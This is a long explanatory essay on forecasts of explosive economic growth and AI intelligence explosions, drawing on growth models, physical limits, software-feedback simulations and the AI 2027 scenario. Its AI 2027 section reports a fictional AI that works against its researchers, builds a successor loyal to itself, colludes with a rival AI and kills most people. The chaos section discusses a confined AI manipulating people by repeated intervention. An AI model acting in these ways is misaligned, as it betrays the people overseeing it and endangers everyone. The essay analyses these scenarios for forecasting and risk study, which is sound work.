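| Output since 10,000 BCE, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| An alternative output series by the economist Brad De Long, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
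| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Adding 19 more years of data moved the preferred date from 2031 to 2047, because recent growth has been slower than the model predicts for an economy this large. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of about 3.7% a year. Putting that rate and an exponent of 0.55 into the formula for $t^*$ gives a wait of about 50 years, until the late 2060s. Growth has also moved away from the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's curve.

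Roodman looked for other places where the model fits poorly by refitting it at each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90% of the simulated histories, and output since 1990 has been unusually low compared with the simulations. The model fits the overall rise in output well but doesn't capture how sudden the industrial revolution was or how steady recent growth has been.

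Even so, the equation has a basis in economic theory. If a country doubles its workers, machines and skills, output should roughly double. If its technology also becomes twice as productive, output quadruples, which leaves far more to invest in the next round. Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s avoids this feedback by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. Roodman points out that the model produces steady growth because Solow built that assumption into it. Roodman's own model likewise produces infinite output because it assumes that technology depends on output.

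He did not take the infinity literally. He thinks it shows that the equation leaves out something that matters when growth is very fast, such as the time new inventions take to spread, changes in how much people save, or limits on energy and natural resources. When he added resources that production uses up, simulated output shot up and then collapsed to zero. The curve gives little help in predicting whether the world economy will boom or crash, but he concluded that both are possible and that the economy is less stable than its recent record suggests.

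### Doubts about the ancient figures

Both approaches depend on estimates of how fast economies grew thousands of years ago. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) examines where those estimates come from. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer used a series of population estimates to argue that growth had accelerated throughout history. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE trace back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found that a single change in the growth rate around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration.

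Roodman had tested how much such errors matter by scaling the oldest output figures up or down by a factor of almost three, and later ones by less. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this moves all the figures in the same direction, so it doesn't test what happens if one ancient figure is too high and the next is too low, which could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

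In a reply to Garfinkel, Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are poor. A 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer parameters than a series of separate modes and fits the better data since 1500. He said that removing the bad data mostly pushes people back towards their priors. The ancient record barely favours either theory over the other.

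Roodman replied to Garfinkel that an explosion requires only an exponent above zero, not Kremer's value of 1. He accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may all be over. He also conceded that, with data this bad, we may not learn more from "fancy math" than from "hand-wavy verbal debate".

### Why growth stopped accelerating, and how AI could restart it

In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman, gives a better argument for explosive growth, one that explains why the acceleration stopped. New ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more people looking for them. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. On this account, we should expect the steady growth of the past century or so.

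AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI workers even if people did not have more children. Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examines whether this could push growth above 30% a year. It finds that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very well for workers. Davidson also argues that even someone who trusts none of these models should give some probability to growth rising a great deal, because it has done so before. AI systems that do AI research could speed this up, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how shortages of human labour, computing power or data could hold back such self-improvement.

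Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the three Mechanize critics of Yudkowsky and Soares, reviewed the arguments in 2023 and also take explosive growth seriously. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that their result and Davidson's depend on the exact value of one exponent. Once machines replace all workers, output depends only on capital raised to some power. Output accelerates toward infinity if that power is above 1, but if it is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth fades.

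That power is $1+b$ in the equation above, so this is the same dispute about one exponent. The objection also applies to steady growth, which requires the power to be exactly 1. Whether it would be above or below 1 in an economy of AI workers depends on how quickly they find new ideas and how quickly ideas get harder to find, which we can't determine from the record of human economies.

### Nordhaus's tests

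Some of the evidence is in current statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015), William Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like as it approached a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. He argued that the outcome depends mainly on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. If they can do so easily, they take over a growing share of production and growth keeps rising; otherwise, the slowest-growing input limits overall growth.

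Nordhaus proposed six tests, and only two favoured a singularity, both weakly. These two showed that capital's share of income was rising and that information technology was becoming a larger part of capital. Productivity growth was slowing, whereas it should speed up if a singularity is approaching. He extended the two favourable trends and put the singularity at around 2100 or later.

Anyone can repeat these tests as new figures come in, whereas most forecasts of the aftermath can't be checked this way. But the tests assume that the economy would approach the singularity gradually. Nordhaus's data stop in the mid-2010s. If AI systems became able to do most jobs within a few years, capital's share of income could rise much faster, and the tests would give little warning.

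### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the most detailed reason to expect a slow acceleration. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that the tasks people do badly or slowly limit the whole. In a simple version of their model, output $Y$ depends on the amounts $Y_i$ of each task:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

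Here $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can make up for another, and it is set below 1. With two tasks and $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula becomes $1/Y = 1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2$. If the economy does 2 units of each task, output is 1. If a machine then does an unlimited amount of the first task, output rises only to 2, because the economy still does only 2 units of the second. If machines also take over the second task and keep improving at it, output is no longer capped.

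Jones and Tonetti used US data to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. They estimate that private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity gains if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. To determine which tasks firms had automated in each year, they queried ChatGPT, a step they call a "heroic measurement".

They then ran the model forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. The second date is close to Roodman's 2047 but isn't independent support for it, because in both his model and theirs, output produces ideas and ideas produce more output.

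Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, and the numbers already differ between two versions of the paper. In the February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they wrote that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers and other sources of productivity combined. In the late March version, they wrote that machines improve at least 3 points faster than workers.

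### What economists expect in 2026

Forecasts for the next decade or two range widely. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites a forecast from the Jones and Tonetti paper that output would be 4% higher by 2040.

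At the other end, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. Since this disagreement is about AI, more data on ancient economies would not resolve it.

Most of these estimates concern the years before an intelligence explosion, or a world without one. A superintelligence would remove most of the mental weak links, but other limits might remain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the case where production requires physical tasks that machines can't take over. Human work would then persist however much computing power there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people checking the machines' work could be the last weak link, because even if AI does 99% of the work, the other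 1% still limits how fast the whole job gets done. That limit holds only if people insist on checking, or are still able to.

Economists on both sides can therefore accept that growth will explode if machines can do every essential task, and stay limited if they can't. They disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last of these tasks, and about whether some will always need people. The long record is weak evidence that the growth rate can change by a large factor, since it has done so at least once.

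### Output, ownership and survival

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson predicted that in an economy of machine workers, wages might fall too low to live on, the wealth of land and business owners would grow about as fast as the economy, and robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. He based these predictions on "basic economic theory and some common sense", not on doubling times. His growth modes would be the same even if the machines' owners shared none of their wealth or the machines had no owners.

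Total output doesn't have to measure what people receive. Roodman suggests that if AI systems are keeping the accounts in a century, they may count the welfare of artificial minds, which could vastly outnumber humans. World output could then keep doubling after people had lost control of it or died out.

Jones thinks weak links could make a disaster more likely even while they slow growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he notes that an attacker may need to break only one link, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an earlier model by Jones that weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. Such a model can show how much risk would be worth accepting for a given amount of growth, but economists still have to get the probability of extinction from another source.

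## Limits set by physics and computation

Roodman's equation reaches infinity, which no real economy can do. A forecaster can instead start from what known physics allows and treat that as a limit on every possible outcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the main premise of this method, which is that a superintelligence will be constrained by the same laws of nature as people and is very unlikely to overturn the laws we already know. This is a much weaker assumption than a growth curve or a theory of what the machines would want. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere used the same kind of argument.

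### Counting doublings of energy use

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts, and the Sun emits about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts in all directions. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use equivalent figures to work out how long growth could last. The number of doublings $n$ between present use $P_0$ and a ceiling $P_{\max}$ is

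$$n = \log_2 \frac{P_{\max}}{P_0}$$

The sunlight reaching Earth is about 8,500 times present use, which is 13 doublings away. The Sun's whole output is about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ times present use, or 44 doublings. If steady doubling began in 2026, energy use would reach the two ceilings in these years:

| Doubling time | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2039 | 2070 |
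| 10 years | 2156 | 2466 |
| 32 years (the average since 1964) | about 2450 | about 3450 |

The ceilings are very secure. If present energy use were twice the estimate, each ceiling would be only one doubling closer. The dates for reaching them are much less secure, because the doubling time doesn't come from physics.

Nuclear fusion could in principle provide more energy than sunlight does, but the waste heat would have to escape into space. The heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after 13 or 14 doublings of energy use, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, so fusion would barely raise the limit set by sunlight. Leaving the solar system wouldn't allow endless growth either. A civilisation that kept doubling its energy use every year would have to expand faster than light once it had spread about 4.3 light-years in every direction, roughly the distance to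 the nearest star.

### The technology and industrial explosions

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that an intelligence explosion would probably lead to two others. The first is a technology explosion, in which AI researchers produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate how much research this would take with a standard model from growth economics:

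$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate and $S$ is research effort. The calculation uses a $\lambda$ of 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and a $\beta$ of 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. In the past, research effort grew by about 4% a year and technology improved by about 1.25% a year. For progress to become ten times faster, effort must first jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Over ten years, effort must therefore increase by a factor of $21.5 \times 1.4^{10}$, or a little over 600.

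In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches human research effort, or about $10^7$ times in total. In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows by about $10^{14}$ times. A stricter requirement of 10,000-fold growth allows for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the conservative scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand.

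That margin depends on the model. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher model, in which many experiments have to wait for earlier ones and extra researchers soon have little to do. A $10^7$-fold increase in effort then raises technological progress to 19.6% a year, above the roughly 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade. This model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" when that is included. The 600 comes from the record of human research and the $10^7$ from extrapolating recent AI trends, and none of these figures is a physical limit.

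Physical limits matter more for the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which robots build factories that make more robots. They think output could double every few years or even months. For example, a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock might do the work of five people who earn $50,000 each, and so pay for itself in under six months. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, which suggests that even faster growth is physically possible.

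Physical limits leave plenty of room for such growth. People produce energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar collectors on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply 100 times as much. Collectors in space could supply a billion times more than that. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) say they cannot think of a plausible case in which a fundamental physical limit stops growth early. This answers the objection that an explosion would soon reach physical limits, but it isn't a reason to expect one.

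Physics also limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so a joule is enough for at most about $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, which allows $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule. Chips now perform about $10^{13}$, so their efficiency could improve about three-million-fold. At Landauer's limit, the Sun's entire output could power about $10^{47}$ erasures a second, similar to the figure in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) for a computer that surrounds the Sun.

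Forethought estimates that effective computing power could grow by a factor of $10^{23}$ using energy captured on Earth, and $10^{32}$ using all of the Sun's. Better software accounts for a factor of $10^{12}$ in both totals, which doesn't follow from any law of physics. It rests on guesses about how efficiently a future AI model would learn compared with a person, and how far people are from the best possible learner. A computer that avoided erasing information could also, in principle, beat Landauer's limit.

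### What it would take to build a Dyson sphere

Capturing nearly all of the Sun's output would require a Dyson sphere, a vast swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that hardly anyone works out how hard it would be to build one. People who expect Dyson spheres or molecular machines within a few years of automated AI research have thought carefully about how capable the AI might become, but they mostly assume that enough capable workers could build such things quickly.

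Denain and Ho want some researchers to choose one technology, define it exactly, state their assumptions about the AI workers, and estimate the time or resources needed to develop it. This doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, because if a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could build molecular machines in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If those systems could not, the remaining disagreement is about which extra abilities would make it possible.

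This sort of engineering forecast has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful forecasts, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures.

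In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly a solar power system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to replace that energy, which limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow. Today's panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers make them to last for decades. Binder designed a flimsier system to last one year. Including the factories, wiring and various delays, he estimates that its shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

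Growth that fast would soon strain some supplies. The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, a little over two doublings from present energy use, although iodine could also come from seawater. Binder also warns that robots and computer chips need longer supply chains than solar panels and might hold growth back more. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

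### Google DeepMind's map of the route to superintelligence

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) examines how AI might progress beyond human level. It defines human-level AI as roughly matching the median person on most mental tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

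Above both they place a theoretical endpoint, Universal AI. This is an idealised learner called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives each one a prior, updates by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on the study, had earlier proposed measuring the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ by its performance across all these environments:

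$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. No agent can score higher than AIXI.

Even this endpoint contains a prior, because the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ depend on the programming language used to measure length. Changing the language alters each length by no more than a fixed amount, but Genewein and colleagues accept that the difference could matter in practice. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and brute-force approximations need enormous increases in computing power for small gains. The theory therefore gives an upper limit on intelligence but does not show how close a real machine could get to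 it.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human level to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI systems than there are people. They think such a group might be superintelligent even if no member were.

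They also list seven possible bottlenecks. Developers might run short of good training data, or of money, chips and energy. Neural networks might be the wrong basis for advanced AI, research might get too hard, and systems trained on human ideas might be unable to form new concepts. People might not be able to test systems more capable than themselves, and governments might deliberately slow development. Each bottleneck has a counteracting factor. For instance, keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but a developer could start running 20 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks.

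Genewein and colleagues leave open how strong each bottleneck is. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either stall before human level or move fairly smoothly into weak superintelligence. They assume that developers will make AI safe enough, so the study includes no prediction of what would happen to people otherwise.

The paper considers whether theory can tell us what a superintelligence will be unable to do, and finds that such results may be "somewhat vacuous in practice". Programs play chess far better than people, even though perfect play would require a search too large for any computer. For the same reason, the known limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Some supposed limits on computing are also only conjectures. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, must grow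 exponentially with the puzzle's size. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations of it from Anthropic's model Claude and from OpenAI. Claude's, a preprint from October 2026, presents an algorithm for 3-SAT that would be faster than the hypothesis allows.

### Chaos and foresight

A superintelligence would also face limits on how far ahead it could forecast, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather, where detailed simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on a place's past climate. In an AI Impacts analysis of pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely adds only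 about four bounces to the forecast.

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, although they say this is unproven. If they are right, some stories about superintelligence are implausible. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes the tone its user takes with the next person, which starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. To plan this, the AI would have to predict many people's reactions in detail, one after another.

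*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this sort of argument would also rule out human planning, yet people live among chaotic systems and still carry out plans. They sometimes do so by controlling a system instead of predicting it. A double pendulum can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter adds that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it.

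This kind of steering usually needs constant correction. Another commenter suggests that if a weakly superintelligent system had to keep intervening to influence someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to free that person from its influence. Chaos is therefore a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could nudge the world once and get the result it planned decades later. It is little obstacle to a superintelligence that stays in contact and keeps adjusting, and a forecaster who knew that system's goal might still predict the outcome.

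### Many possible worlds and no odds

Physics rules out infinite output and a century in which energy use doubles every year. It allows a world that uses all the sunlight reaching Earth, whether that world is full of prosperous people or has no people in it. It is also consistent with governments stopping the growth after three doublings.

A forecaster can't get odds from physical limits alone, even by applying the principle of indifference, because the result depends on what is treated as equally probable. Suppose energy use finally settles somewhere between today's level and the Sun's total output. If every wattage in that range is equally probable, the chance that it settles below the sunlight reaching Earth is about one in two billion. If every doubling is equally probable, the chance is about 30%. To choose between those answers, the forecaster needs a prior about where growth tends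 to stop.

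## Models of the feedback loop and the AI 2027 scenario

Physical limits don't determine how quickly AI systems would approach them. Several researchers have tried to estimate that speed by simulating the feedback loop. Most of their models hold the supply of computer chips fixed to show how far AI could advance through better software alone. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion. It could be especially fast because it wouldn't depend on building new chip factories.

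### The number that decides between a runaway and a fizzle

Models of the feedback loop depend heavily on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency has doubled if new methods let a developer train an equally good AI system with half the computing power. If doubling cumulative research effort would make software four times as efficient, $r$ is 2.

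Suppose AI systems take over all the research while the number of chips stays the same. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But each doubling also needs more research than the one before, by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the previous one:

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

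If the first doubling takes six months, the loop develops like this:

| $r$ | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1 | the same time as the last | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 7 years | 27 years |

With an $r$ of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 20.5 months. This follows Roodman's growth equation, with $b$ equal to $1 - 1/r$, or 0.5. In reality, progress would accelerate only until it neared some limit on software efficiency. With an $r$ of 0.7, software never stops improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms for the two cases, "foom" and "fizzle".

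### Why $r$ is hard to measure

No company has yet handed all its research to AI systems, so researchers estimate $r$ from years when people did the work. They usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for those inputs. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put $r$ above 1.

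During those years, however, companies also trained their models with more and more computing power, and some methods are useful only at large scale. In Davidson's made-up example, a design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and by 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. If computing power stopped growing, developers would gain much less from discovering a design like that.

Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. In another made-up example, a company trains its 2026 model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3 times. A fairer test would use the new methods to train a model at the 2025 scale of $10^{25}$ operations. If the old methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match that smaller model, the gain is only 2.5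 times. Because $r$ is a ratio of growth rates, this correction would reduce it by about a quarter. That would hardly matter if $r$ were 3, but it would lower an $r$ of 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If AI labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments is fixed, doubling research effort takes four times as much labour, so $r$ has to exceed 2, not 1, for progress to run away. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If experiments became cheaper as fast as software improved, the threshold would fall back to 1.

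How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI progress depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which is the $\sigma$ in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates $\sigma$ from data on leading AI companies. In one version of the analysis, labour replaces computing power easily, but in another, which accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest models, it hardly does so at all.

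### The Forethought simulation

The most explicit attempt to turn these uncertainties into odds is Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, they estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent overall pace, including growth in computing power.

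Their model has three main inputs. The first is the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. They let it range from 2 to 32 times, largely on judgement. The second is $r$, which they let range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on the historical record with adjustments. The third is how far software efficiency is from its limit. To estimate this, Davidson asked various people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the answers. He called these estimates especially speculative and has accepted that critics could fairly ask for a much wider range.

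The ceiling is still disputed. One estimate implies that an ideal learner could manage with a brain the size of a honeybee's if it studied for a million years, but James Tillman, a colleague of Davidson's, doubts that estimate, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

The simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges and counts how often progress exceeds a given amount. It treats each doubling within a range as equally probable, which applies the principle of indifference to doublings. A rough calculation shows how much this assumption affects the results. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for about half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. If the initial speed-up held steady, it would have to be at least 6 times to produce that much progress in one year.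 The chance of drawing a number above 6 from their range is 60%. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 20 times, which has a 17% chance.

These figures almost match the published ones, although the calculation ignores the ceiling and treats $r$ as exactly 1. Much of the headline result therefore comes from the range chosen for the initial speed-up. With a range of 1 to 16 times, the same calculation would give 35% instead of 60%.

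### AI 2027 and its two endings

The best-known forecast built on this loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

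The scenario's pace comes from a separate takeoff forecast. It divides the route into steps, from an AI that can replace the best programmers to a superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters guessed how long human researchers would need on their own and how many times faster AI would make the work, with no records of either to go on. They thought people alone might need around 20 years for one of the later steps and most of a century for the last. At 50 times the speed, 20 years of work takes about five months. Speedups like this take the scenario from superhuman programmers in March 2027 to superintelligence around the end of that year.

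The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027, when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is working against them. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the government's trust and strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The AI systems build a robot economy and in 2030 kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers replace it with systems whose reasoning people can read. Those systems become superintelligent and stay obedient. Most people become rich, but a small group controls the AI.

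Both endings include an intelligence explosion. They diverge because of a committee's decision and because researchers in one ending succeed in building an AI that obeys. The takeoff forecast gives no odds for either event. Kokotajlo and colleagues reached the extinction ending without planning it, by repeatedly writing what seemed likely to happen next. They added the hopeful ending afterwards to show how things could go better from roughly the same premises.

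AI 2027 calls predicting how superhuman AI would go "an impossible task", harder than predicting a third world war, and says the forecasters' uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026. It still describes the exercise as useful, as war games are useful to an army, because a complete story can expose questions that people have missed. The year in the title was the single year the forecasters thought most likely for human-level AI when they published, but their median estimates were later.

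### titotal's critique and the revisions

The blogger titotal, who also worked out the odds of beating Magnus Carlsen, published a long critique in June 2025 of the model behind the scenario's dates. Part of that model extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete, measured by how long they take people. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take

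$$\frac{5}{1 - 0.9} = 50 \text{ months}$$

In the model, AI can do tasks of any length after 50 months, regardless of the starting point. A system that can manage one-second tasks and a system that can manage one-day tasks get there at the same time. titotal objected that there was little evidence for this curve, that it fitted past data poorly, and that several other curves fitted at least as well but gave very different dates.

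Eli Lifland, who had led work on the model, accepted some of the criticisms and made corrections that moved the forecast later. He defended the general shape of the curve, arguing that an AI that can do everything people can do should be able to handle tasks of any length, so at some point the length of tasks AI can handle has to grow faster than exponentially. That is a reasonable argument that such growth will happen eventually, but it doesn't show that it starts now or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

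The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mostly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. Eleven months later, the group moved its forecasts earlier again because of evidence about the size of this speedup.

### How well Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did

In August 2021, more than a year before the launch of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. He correctly predicted that AI systems would reason step by step in words, that developers would use more computing power on running models to get better answers, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls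 on chip exports.

Other predictions were less accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, at expert level in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already competing with strong human players in 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described.

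This is a good record for a detailed scenario written in 2021, and a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about the next year or two of AI development. It is much weaker evidence about the world after an intelligence explosion. People who expect a deadly superintelligence and people who expect a harmless one could both have predicted export controls and expensive training runs. The scenario also stops before AI takes over AI research. Its successes came from projecting trends in a world where people still did most of that research, while AI 2027 forecasts what happens after AI takes it over.

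### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026, one part of the loop could be measured. From August to October, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

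METR measured progress mainly by a combined score on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain that gap, METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

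*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work.

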